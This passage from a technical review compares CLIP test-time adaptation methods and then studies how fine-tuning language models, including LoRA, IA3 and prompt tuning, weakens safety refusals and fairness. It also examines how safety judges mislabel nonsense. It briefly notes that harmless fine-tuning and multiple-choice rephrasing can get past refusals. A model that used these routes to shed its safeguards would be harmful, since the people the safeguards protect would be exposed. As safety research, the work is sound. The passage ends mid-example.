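For anomaly detection, the team removed half of each dataset's classes from the list of possible answers and treated their images as anomalies. Every method lowered the average AUROC, but only by 0.6 to 4.1 points. CLIP was a poor detector even before adaptation. On aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart even when the right answer is on the list, its AUROC was 31%, well below chance.

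Some methods greatly improved accuracy under attack. ZERO, R-TPT and MTA combine information from many altered versions of the image, and the alterations probably disrupt the attack. TPT still takes its final answer from a single version, and the attack succeeded every time. However, Sheng and colleagues designed the attacked images to fool unchanged CLIP, because some adaptation methods have steps that gradients can't pass through. An attacker who knew about the adaptation could probably do more damage, so 39% is an optimistic figure. (The table uses ImageNet because the paper's average for the specialised datasets is unreliable. Its aircraft column almost exactly repeats clean accuracies from a different network.)

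### What the online methods cost

Online methods also made calibration worse. ECALP had the highest accuracy on the specialised datasets but the worst calibration, with an average error of 32.2%. On aircraft, its accuracy was about 17% and its calibration error was 73%, so it must have been extremely confident in many wrong answers. DynaPrompt harmed calibration the least, with an average error of 7.4%, but raised accuracy by less than one point.

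Sheng and colleagues mixed anomalies or attacked images into the stream of test images and checked whether online methods became less accurate on the ordinary images. They didn't measure how well these methods detect anomalies. The check matters only for online methods, because an episodic method resets before the next image.

| Online method | Change with anomalies in the stream (points) | Change with attacked images in the stream (points) |
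|---|---|---|
| TDA | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| DMN, light alterations only | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| DMN | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| OnZeta | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| BoostAdapter | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| DPE | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| ECALP | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| DynaPrompt | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Most of these changes are small, but they are averages over ten datasets. On satellite images, attacked inputs cut the accuracy of the lighter version of DMN from 35.8% to 14.8%, well below the 23.1% of unchanged CLIP. That dataset accounts for the method's entire average loss. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store attacked images in memory and then compare later images with them.

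### Why lowering entropy raises confidence

Suppose CLIP gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Their entropy $H$, using natural logarithms, is 1.03. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ before CLIP turns the scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\ln p_k + H)$$

A step that lowers the entropy raises the score of any class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.36 here, and lowers the others. This is the result of one step of size 4:

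| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Change in score | +0.67 | −0.21 | −0.46 | |
| Probability after | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so confidence in A rises whether or not A is right. If A is correct for half of the images with these probabilities, the model starts perfectly calibrated and ends up 23 points too confident, while its accuracy stays the same.

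TPT can improve accuracy because it uses several versions of the image. If $p_i$ is the prediction for version $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ versions, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,\bar p)$$

The first term falls when the model becomes more confident about each version, and the second falls when its predictions for the versions agree more. If the model slightly favours the wrong class for the original image but favours the right one for most of the other versions, making the predictions agree can correct the answer. R-TPT minimises only the first term, and its calibration error with ResNet-50 was almost identical to TPT's. This is consistent with the first term causing the overconfidence, although R-TPT also combines the versions differently from TPT.

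Minimising entropy can't fully explain the poor calibration, because ECALP doesn't do it. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and spreads labels between neighbours. Sheng and colleagues attribute the poor calibration more generally to methods that assign very high probabilities to improve accuracy.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the drop in anomaly detection either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adaptation must have changed that order, so that some anomalies now receive higher confidence than normal images.

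### Calibration terms for test-time tuning

C-TPT tries to limit the damage by spreading the class descriptions' vectors further from their average. (Sheng and colleagues describe it as drawing them together, but the papers that build on it agree that it spreads them.) Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, point out that two classes can still end up almost on top of each other when the average distance is large. Their method looks at each class's nearest neighbour:

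$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\ne i}\theta_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors for classes $i$ and $j$. A-TPT minimises TPT's entropy loss minus $\lambda$ times AD, so it pushes the closest classes apart while it adapts the prompt. The constant $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

With ResNet-50, over ImageNet and the same ten specialised datasets, the averages were:

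| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 55.9 | 5.61 |
| TPT | 57.7 | 11.70 |
| C-TPT | 57.8 | 6.19 |
| O-TPT, which pushes the vectors towards right angles | 57.5 | 5.45 |
| A-TPT | 57.5 | 2.92 |

A-TPT kept most of TPT's accuracy gain and had about half the calibration error of unchanged CLIP, so lower entropy doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. But textures and satellite images account for about four-fifths of its advantage over O-TPT. The results for TPT and C-TPT are close to those of Sheng and colleagues, which makes them more trustworthy, but that comparison didn't include A-TPT.

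The A-TPT paper also reports lower calibration error than C-TPT and O-TPT on the ImageNet variants, and lower error than O-TPT on several medical datasets. The main results cover only accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether A-TPT avoids the loss in anomaly detection or helps resist attacks.

### Calibration terms for labelled prompt tuning

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* that prompt tuning on labelled examples tends to leave CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones. Raising or lowering all the confidence scores together would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

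Their method adds two terms to the usual training loss. One rewards a large, steady margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. The other keeps the mean and spread of the class descriptions' vectors close to their values in the original CLIP. The averages over 11 datasets with CoOp were:

| Method | Trained classes: accuracy (%) | Trained classes: calibration error (%) | New classes: accuracy (%) | New classes: calibration error (%) |
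|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 69.5 | 3.58 | 74.3 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 81.0 | 6.35 | 68.3 | 12.45 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 83.1 | 2.96 | 66.9 | 9.45 |
| CoOp with both terms | 82.6 | 2.93 | 69.3 | 4.79 |

Temperature scaling was just as good on the trained classes and much worse on the new ones. It can't change accuracy, so the differences in accuracy between CoOp with and without it must come from separate training runs. Gaps of a point or two therefore mean little. On new classes, even the best version of CoOp was five points less accurate than unchanged CLIP and no better calibrated. Someone who expects many new classes might do better without tuning the prompt.

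The second term seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration on new classes. In a test with MaPLe on ten datasets, the paper reports an average calibration error of 5.09% for the margin term alone. However, the ten individual results average 6.15%, the same as for MaPLe without either term. Adding the second term lowered the average to 4.48%. The main results again cover accuracy and calibration but not anomaly detection or attacks.

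Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, explain the underconfidence with geometry. If the vectors for classes $j$ and $k$ are at an angle $\theta_{jk}$, their probabilities satisfy

$$\left|\ln\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le \frac{2}{\tau}\sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and an angle of one degree, the right-hand side is 1.75. In a task with only those two classes, the model's confidence could never exceed about 85%, however clear the image. Tuning can push class vectors this close together. It can also move them away from their original positions, and the paper links this shift to overconfidence on new classes.

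M-PFT adds one term that separates the closest classes and another that keeps each class near its original vector. The team tested it with nine prompt-tuning methods on 15 datasets and reports lower average calibration error on new classes, competitive calibration on the classes used in training, and similar accuracy.

### Adapting only some images

TPT lowers the entropy of the model's average prediction across versions of an image. If the model already gives the same answer for most versions, this can do little except raise confidence. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TPT corrected a wrong answer for fewer than 10% of the images in ImageNet and EuroSAT. For the rest, the answer stayed right, stayed wrong or changed from right to wrong.

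One proposed method checks, before adapting, how much CLIP's predictions agree across versions of an image. Its score is the share of confidently classified versions that receive the same label as the original image, with more weight on versions whose probabilities are also similar. When agreement is high, the method skips adaptation and keeps CLIP's original prediction.

On ImageNet and its variants, the score separated useless adaptations from useful ones with an average AUROC of 89% for TPT, compared with 61% for a score based on the highest class probability. Jiang and colleagues could skip about 85% of adaptations without losing accuracy. This AUROC measures how well the score predicts whether adaptation will help, not how well it detects anomalies.

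They also report that skipping preserves the calibration of test-time methods designed to be well calibrated. It might improve the calibration of plain TPT, since it avoids many of the updates that raise confidence without correcting a wrong prediction.

### Training for OOD accuracy and anomaly detection together

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, tried to make CLIP better at recognising known classes in new styles and at rejecting unknown classes. They start with a new anomaly score, which measures how much an image's energy rises when its highest similarity to any class is set to zero. A small rise suggests an anomaly. The energy is $E = -\ln\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$, where $s_j$ is the image's cosine similarity to class $j$.

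For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 give a rise of 5.0 because the best match is much higher than the others, while similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 give a rise of only 1.1. In its experiments, the team calculates the rise separately for each of the two best matches and averages the results.

Zhu and colleagues' training method, EBM, tunes a prompt on 16 labelled images per class. It also masks part of each image's features and penalises the resulting change in energy. They prove that, under certain conditions, this raises a lower bound on the anomaly score of known classes and makes the training loss behave more similarly on masked and unmasked features, which they connect to OOD accuracy.

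The main test treated 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as anomalies. The OOD data came from the four ImageNet variants, and the detector had to separate known classes in these variants from the unknown classes.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Anomaly detection (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.1 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
| CRoFT | 82.0 | 62.8 | 76.3 |
| GalLoP | 84.5 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
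| EBM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 81.9 |

GalLoP had the best ID accuracy but was barely better than chance at detecting anomalies, even though it was also designed to do well on OOD accuracy and anomaly detection. EBM had the best OOD accuracy, but only by half a point over CRoFT. Its lead in anomaly detection was much larger, though part of that lead may come from the new detection score, which EBM used and the other methods did not. Switching from a standard score to the new one raised untuned CLIP's AUROC on this test from 75.7% to 78.7%.

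A second test, on two collections of images in several styles, helps separate the two effects. With the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass, unchanged CLIP with the standard score let through 27.2% of anomalies on average. With the same score, CoOp let through 24.0% and EBM 22.2%. The new score lowered EBM's rate only slightly further, to 21.0%. EBM also raised OOD accuracy on the harder collection, VLCS, from 75.1% to 81.7%, so anomaly detection and generalisation can improve together.

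The main results don't include calibration or attacks. Calibration is especially worth checking because, when only the best match is set to zero, the rise in energy is almost exactly $-\ln(1-p_1)$, where $p_1$ is the model's confidence in its answer. Training that increases this rise for known classes may therefore make the model more confident, whether or not its accuracy rises to match.

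## Four ways of fine-tuning language models, compared on safety and fairness

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when nothing in the training data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each model answered 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage that it judged highly harmful:

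| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Training settings strongly affected the rate of harmful answers. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate rose from 16.1% to 46.4% when the team raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 128 examples to 16. Longer training didn't steadily raise the rate. GPT-3.5's was 31.8% after one epoch and 23.0% after five, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

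Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of a safety-aligned Llama 3 model from 0% to 59.6%. The same training did much less damage to two other abilities the models had acquired, so refusals seem unusually fragile.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) can make a model less safe even though it trains fewer parameters. Taraghi and colleagues point out that in experiments by Qi and colleagues, LoRA and two other PEFT methods could harm safety more than full fine-tuning did. Taraghi's team examines how much the choice of PEFT method matters.

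### How the comparison worked

Taraghi and colleagues applied LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-Tuning to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma. They used about 20,800 training examples from either UltraChat or UltraFeedback, two conversational datasets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. The six settings were:

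| Training | Data | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraChat | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |

The team ran every combination three times, except that technical problems ruled out DPO on Gemma. This gave 264 models.

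The safety test reuses the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, 30 in each of 11 categories. The safety score is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2, an automated judge, labels safe. GPT-4o also graded each model's answers to 100 unused prompts from the dataset that model had trained on, to test whether the model could still hold a conversation.

The team measured fairness with BBQ-Lite, a set of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. In one question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no more information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the boy is afraid of failing, which makes "the boy" correct.

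Besides accuracy, the test gives a bias score. If $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name a group and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype, then

$$b = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1, \qquad b_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\,b$$

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 30 and goes against it in 10. Then $b = 2 \times 30/40 - 1 = 0.5$, and the ambiguous bias score is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A model that named one of the two groups at random every time would have a bias score of about zero but get every ambiguous question wrong, so a low bias score is a good result only if accuracy is also high.

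### An average that hides the differences

The team removed 29 models that had failed or could no longer converse properly. Across the other 235, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but the four methods had quite different effects on safety.

IA3 was the most stable, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, and it raised safety by a small but statistically significant amount. P-Tuning was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 10.88 points, and it lowered safety in all 11 categories. Prompt tuning lowered safety in seven categories. LoRA raised safety in six, but its overall gain was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.059$).

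Taraghi and colleagues group LoRA and IA3 as adapter-based methods and recommend them over the two prompt-based ones. The safety evidence is stronger for IA3, which was significantly safer than both prompt-based methods. LoRA was significantly safer than P-Tuning only.

Averaged over all the models, safety fell by 7.4 points in the fraud category, 6.2 in adult content and 4.9 in child abuse, but rose by 1.9 in malware. Qi and colleagues had found both fraud and malware to be among the more vulnerable categories, which matches the result for fraud but not for malware. A single model's score in one category is very coarse, since changing one of the 30 answers moves it by 3.3 points.

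The other training choices mattered less. The dataset, number of epochs and learning rate had no significant effect on overall safety. Results varied much less with DPO than with SFT (a standard deviation of 3.45 against 9.85), perhaps partly because the DPO results did not include Gemma. Average safety differed by less than two points between the two methods.

### What the starting model contributes

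The four models started from very different levels of safety, which limits how far each could rise:

| Base model | Safety before (%) | Largest possible gain (points) | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 93.9 | 6.1 | Little change with any method |
| Gemma | 92.1 | 7.9 | The only significant average decline |
| Qwen2.5 | 83.9 | 16.1 | Slight gains on average |
| Mistral | 55.2 | 44.8 | Frequent gains with LoRA and IA3, large losses with P-Tuning |

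Mistral probably accounts for most of LoRA's apparent benefit. In the five-epoch SFT runs at the lower learning rate, LoRA raised safety by an average of 4.9 points across the four base models. The study describes the other three models as changing little under LoRA, so Mistral must have gained about 20 points. Mistral had no safety training to lose, and it may have learned to answer more cautiously from ordinary conversations, so its gain isn't evidence that LoRA protects refusals a model has already learned. LoRA made little difference to Llama 3, which is the relevant result for someone starting from that model.

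This may also explain part of the contrast with the 2023 results. Llama-2 gave highly harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests before fine-tuning, so it had almost no room to improve. But the two studies also used different training data and judges, so the starting level is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It's less clear why Gemma lost safety when Llama 3 didn't, since both began above 92%. Taraghi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the neurons most involved in safety are in Gemma's first and last layers, but mainly in the deeper layers of Llama 2 and Mistral. They suggest this makes Gemma easier to disrupt, but didn't test the idea.

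### Fairness moves separately

Fine-tuning lowered fairness more consistently than safety. Accuracy on BBQ-Lite fell significantly on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For a quarter of the models, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 13 points or more, which means they guessed more often when a question, such as who was bad at maths, couldn't be answered from the information given.

Fine-tuning barely changed Llama 3's safety scores but caused one of the steepest drops in fairness accuracy, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed its main side effect. Qwen2.5, which answered 95% of ambiguous questions correctly before fine-tuning, was the only base model without a significant overall drop in accuracy. LoRA tended to raise safety but lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions, while IA3 had no significant overall effect on any fairness score.

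Across all the models, safety was positively correlated with fairness accuracy and conversational quality, while the ambiguous bias score was uncorrelated with them. Among the IA3 models alone, higher safety mostly went with lower accuracy and quality. Pooling the four methods hid this reversal, as can happen with image classifiers.

The study has no fully fine-tuned models for comparison, so it can't show whether PEFT itself caused the loss of fairness. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) made that comparison for LoRA and found no consistent pattern of worse subgroup fairness. In one image test, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning when both used the same pretrained network, but the difference disappeared with a stronger network.

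### The effect of leaving out failed models

Of the 29 models that Taraghi and colleagues removed, ten produced invalid probabilities and couldn't generate answers. The other 19 had lost so much conversational quality, up to 85%, that the team considered their safety scores meaningless. Removing these models is reasonable when estimating how safe a usable model will be, because few developers would deploy a chatbot that can't converse, but less reasonable when estimating how risky a method is to try.

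Of the 19 models removed for low quality, 13 were Llama 3 models adapted with prompt tuning. The study trained only 18 such models, so at most five remained as evidence that Llama 3 is stable under prompt tuning.

The paper's appendices contain enough data to estimate the effect of excluding broken models. In the five-epoch SFT runs at the lower learning rate, prompt tuning lowered average safety by 6.3 points after the exclusions. A later check on the same setting kept every run, and Llama Guard labelled 28.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 18.7% for the base models, a loss of 10.1 points. For the other three methods, the two ways of calculating the change agree to within 0.2 points, so the exclusions probably made prompt tuning look almost four points safer in this setting.

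Some of the extra answers labelled unsafe could be nonsense that Llama Guard misclassified as harmful. But GPT-4.1 labelled 28.5% of the same answers unsafe, so the figure doesn't depend on Llama Guard alone. Both judges ranked the four methods in the same order, although the gap between IA3 and P-Tuning was 16 points with Llama Guard and 11 with GPT-4.1.

A revised version of the study adds 96 models trained on CodeAlpaca, a set of harmless programming tasks. Their average loss of safety was statistically significant, as were the changes in nine of the 11 categories. Their safety didn't differ significantly from that of matching models trained on conversations, so the risk isn't limited to conversational data. But the team had no suitable quality test for code, so it didn't remove any low-quality models, and broken models may have contributed to the loss.

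The quality check for the main experiments is also narrow. Each model answered new prompts from the dataset it had trained on, one turn at a time. A model could pass while losing abilities that the dataset doesn't cover. None of the tests used harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a rise in safety could also mean the model refuses too much.

### Whether the method or its settings matter

For the revision, the team also varied the main setting of each method. They trained 84 more models, again with five epochs of SFT at the lower learning rate, and compared them with the originals. The table shows average changes from the base models, in percentage points. A "virtual token" is one of the trainable vectors in the prompt.

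| Method | Setting | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4 (original) | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA | Rank 8 | +6.1 | −7.4 | −7.3 |
| LoRA | Rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 20 virtual tokens (original) | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 50 virtual tokens | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 virtual tokens | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
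| P-Tuning | 20 virtual tokens (original) | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| P-Tuning | 50 virtual tokens | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| P-Tuning | 100 virtual tokens | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects but not the broad pattern. That holds for LoRA and prompt tuning, but not for the safety of P-Tuning, which went from the worst result in the table to a small gain when the prompt grew from 20 vectors to 50. The finding that P-Tuning is the least safe method therefore seems specific to prompts of 20 vectors. The loss of fairness looks more robust, since it appeared at every prompt length.

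None of the pairwise tests between settings could have been significant, because each compares averages for only four base models and the smallest possible $p$-value is therefore $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. Chance could still explain part of the jump. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that measured harmfulness varied even between models that differed only in their random seed. Running each combination three times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

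The P-Tuning result also weakens the paper's explanation for the difference between the two families. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapters leave the model's safeguards mostly intact, while trained prompts change the input and can bypass them. But all four methods freeze the original weights, and a prompt of 50 vectors changes the input just as a prompt of 20 does.

The starting point of training may matter more. LoRA and IA3 both start with a model that behaves exactly like the original. The prompt-based methods start by putting random vectors in front of every request, which disturbs the model before any training. If the learning rate is low, much of this randomness may remain after training. This would fit the results for prompt tuning, where longer prompts did more damage, but not those for P-Tuning. Testing the models with untrained random prompts would show how much of the damage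 was present before training.

A low learning rate could also make IA3 look stable by hardly changing the model. In the same five-epoch setting, IA3's average change was 0.000 on all four fairness scores. But when the team used the same learning rate and rescaled the attention layer's keys instead of its queries, ambiguous accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Either IA3 is very sensitive to where its vectors are applied, or the reported zeros contain a mistake.

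Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that compare PEFT methods. Only seven clearly tuned the learning rate separately for each method, using validation data to choose from at least three candidates. Only nine clearly trained both the new method and its main rival more than once and reported the variation between runs. Taraghi and colleagues repeated their runs, but they gave all four methods the same two learning rates, so a method could do badly just because neither rate suited it.

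Li and colleagues then compared LoRA with five related methods on mathematics, programming and image generation, tuning the learning rate for each. The methods often reached similar task scores but differed more consistently in how much they forgot. For the language models, the team measured forgetting by how much worse a model became at predicting encyclopaedia text. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the pretrained weights, often forgot more.

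These results make it more plausible that PEFT methods have different side effects even after careful tuning. They don't confirm the safety ranking, because the experiments didn't measure refusals and didn't include IA3, prompt tuning or P-Tuning. Confirming it would require rerunning the four-method comparison with the learning rate and prompt length tuned separately for each method, and reporting all runs, including failed ones.

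## Fine-tuning language models to a task target before measuring safety

Many studies of fine-tuning and safety fix the amount of training in advance. For example, Taraghi and colleagues trained for one or five epochs, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of harmless training data, compares models after 300 training steps. Developers are more likely to train until the model does its task well and then deploy the checkpoint with the best score. A checkpoint that has learned very little may look safe, but developers would have no reason to deploy it.

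Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should compare models' safety only after tuning each model to do a specific task well. They point to SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two well-known methods for keeping a model safe during LoRA fine-tuning. The original experiments on these methods differed in the layers trained, the rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. If one paper reports fewer harmful answers than the other, we can't tell whether the method or one of these choices is responsible.

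### Four models and five datasets

The team started from the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). They fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science | 2,201 | 1 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions about a passage | 9,064 | 4 |
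| GSM8K | School maths problems with worked solutions | 7,473 | 288 |
| Science10k | Science questions with reasoning | 8,500 | 339 |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 12,750 | 676 |

The team fine-tuned each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, which combined a rank of 16 or 64 with training either two of the attention matrices or all linear layers. Saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs produced 400 LoRA checkpoints. For the four datasets with checkable answers, the team could pick the most accurate checkpoint. Alpaca has no standard measure of accuracy, so they used it mainly to compare ways of measuring safety. They tested safety on the 1,840 harmful questions described earlier, using Llama Guard 3 to judge harmfulness and SORRY-Bench's judge to measure compliance.

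The search for a good checkpoint did not vary the learning rate from 0.0002, which may be a serious omission. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update while fine-tuning a Llama-2 chat model on everyday instructions. With better settings, the model answered about 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, down from 16%, and scored similarly on a test of following instructions. A loss of safety caused by a poorly chosen learning rate can therefore look like an unavoidable effect of fine-tuning.

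### Harmfulness often rose and then fell

Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly every model and task, and was generally highest after the fifth epoch. Harmfulness usually rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. Qwen-4B, which started with a harmfulness rate of 27%, was safer. Only Llama-1B was more harmful on average. A study that stopped after one epoch would have measured these models when they were near their most harmful, and probably wouldn't have tested the checkpoints that a developer would choose.

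Nobody has explained this recovery, and it doesn't always happen. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Alpaca and Dolly. Over five epochs, harmfulness rose or stayed at its new, higher level in all four cases.

Part of the disagreement may come from the judge. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance, whereas the recovery appears in Llama Guard's harmfulness scores. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored Llama-1B both ways, its harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs while its compliance rose. The two studies may therefore agree about Llama-1B more than their main results suggest. They also used different learning rates, 0.0002 and 0.00002, but a higher rate is unlikely to explain the recovery, because Kim and colleagues found that it kept unsafe answers common even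 after many epochs.

### When a judge mistakes nonsense for harm

Safety appeared to fall most after fine-tuning on ARC, where the answers were shortest. The most accurate Qwen-4B checkpoint had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. For Qwen-8B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

When the team read the answers, they found that the models had learned to reply with a single letter even when the question wasn't multiple-choice. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. "Safe" would usually be the better label, because a reply of "C" doesn't help someone who asks how to poison a teacher. Llama Guard's training data probably included few such replies, and it may have relied on the harmful question because the reply contained so little information.

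The ARC models may still have been unsafe. A one-word reply can be harmful, for instance if a user asks whether a legal loophole would let them enslave someone and the model replies "True". Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions can bypass refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest testing these models with harmful questions in the format of the task they were tuned for, since that is how people would use them.

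How a study counts nonsensical answers can change its harmfulness rate a lot. Suppose a model gives 60 coherent answers, six of them harmful, and 40 nonsensical ones. The harmfulness rate is 26% if the judge labels half of the nonsensical answers unsafe, 6% if they all count as safe, and 10% if they are left out.

Researchers don't agree on how to score incoherent answers. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) counts them as safe, while *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one category for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful elements. Separate categories seem better, because a completely broken model would get a perfect safety score if all nonsense counted as safe.

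Using several judges is only a partial solution. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels an answer unsafe when at least two of three judges flag it, which helps if the judges make different mistakes, but they may well make the same ones on strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-checked labels from tests in which someone attacks a model, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One reason it gives is that attacks can produce distorted text with high perplexity. On Qwen-4B, harmfulness scores also rose with perplexity, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the two together.

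### When the measure changes the conclusion

Compliance and harmfulness rates can also differ when answers are coherent. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca were less likely to produce nonsense, but their compliance rates were generally higher than their harmfulness rates, so some answers counted as compliance without being harmful. The two rates were more closely correlated in the larger models.

For example, Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner, and SORRY-Bench's judge labelled both answers as compliance. The Mistral model wrote a list of abuse, which an automated toxicity test scored at 0.90 out of 1. The Llama model wrote a mild remark about the economy, which scored 0.04.

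The measured change in safety also depends on the choice of questions. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench's questions, but more harmful on a set of 500 questions selected for clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard judged both sets of answers, so a difference in judges can't explain the result. A paper that used only one set could report that maths training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on the set.

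*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. SORRY-Bench includes medical, financial and legal advice, so its results may depend more on the judge than results from a benchmark about violent crime would.

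### How SafeLoRA changes an update

SafeLoRA tries to restore safety after LoRA training has finished, without any extra data or training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two public versions of a model, the chat version and the plain pretrained version. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

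$V$ is the change that turned the pretrained model into a chatbot, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is its overall size. If $\Delta W$ is the change that LoRA made to the layer, then $C\Delta W$ is a version of that change which favours the directions in $V$. The method measures how similar the two are:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

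The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, SafeLoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise, it leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged.

Here is a small invented example with a threshold of 0.35:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad C\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

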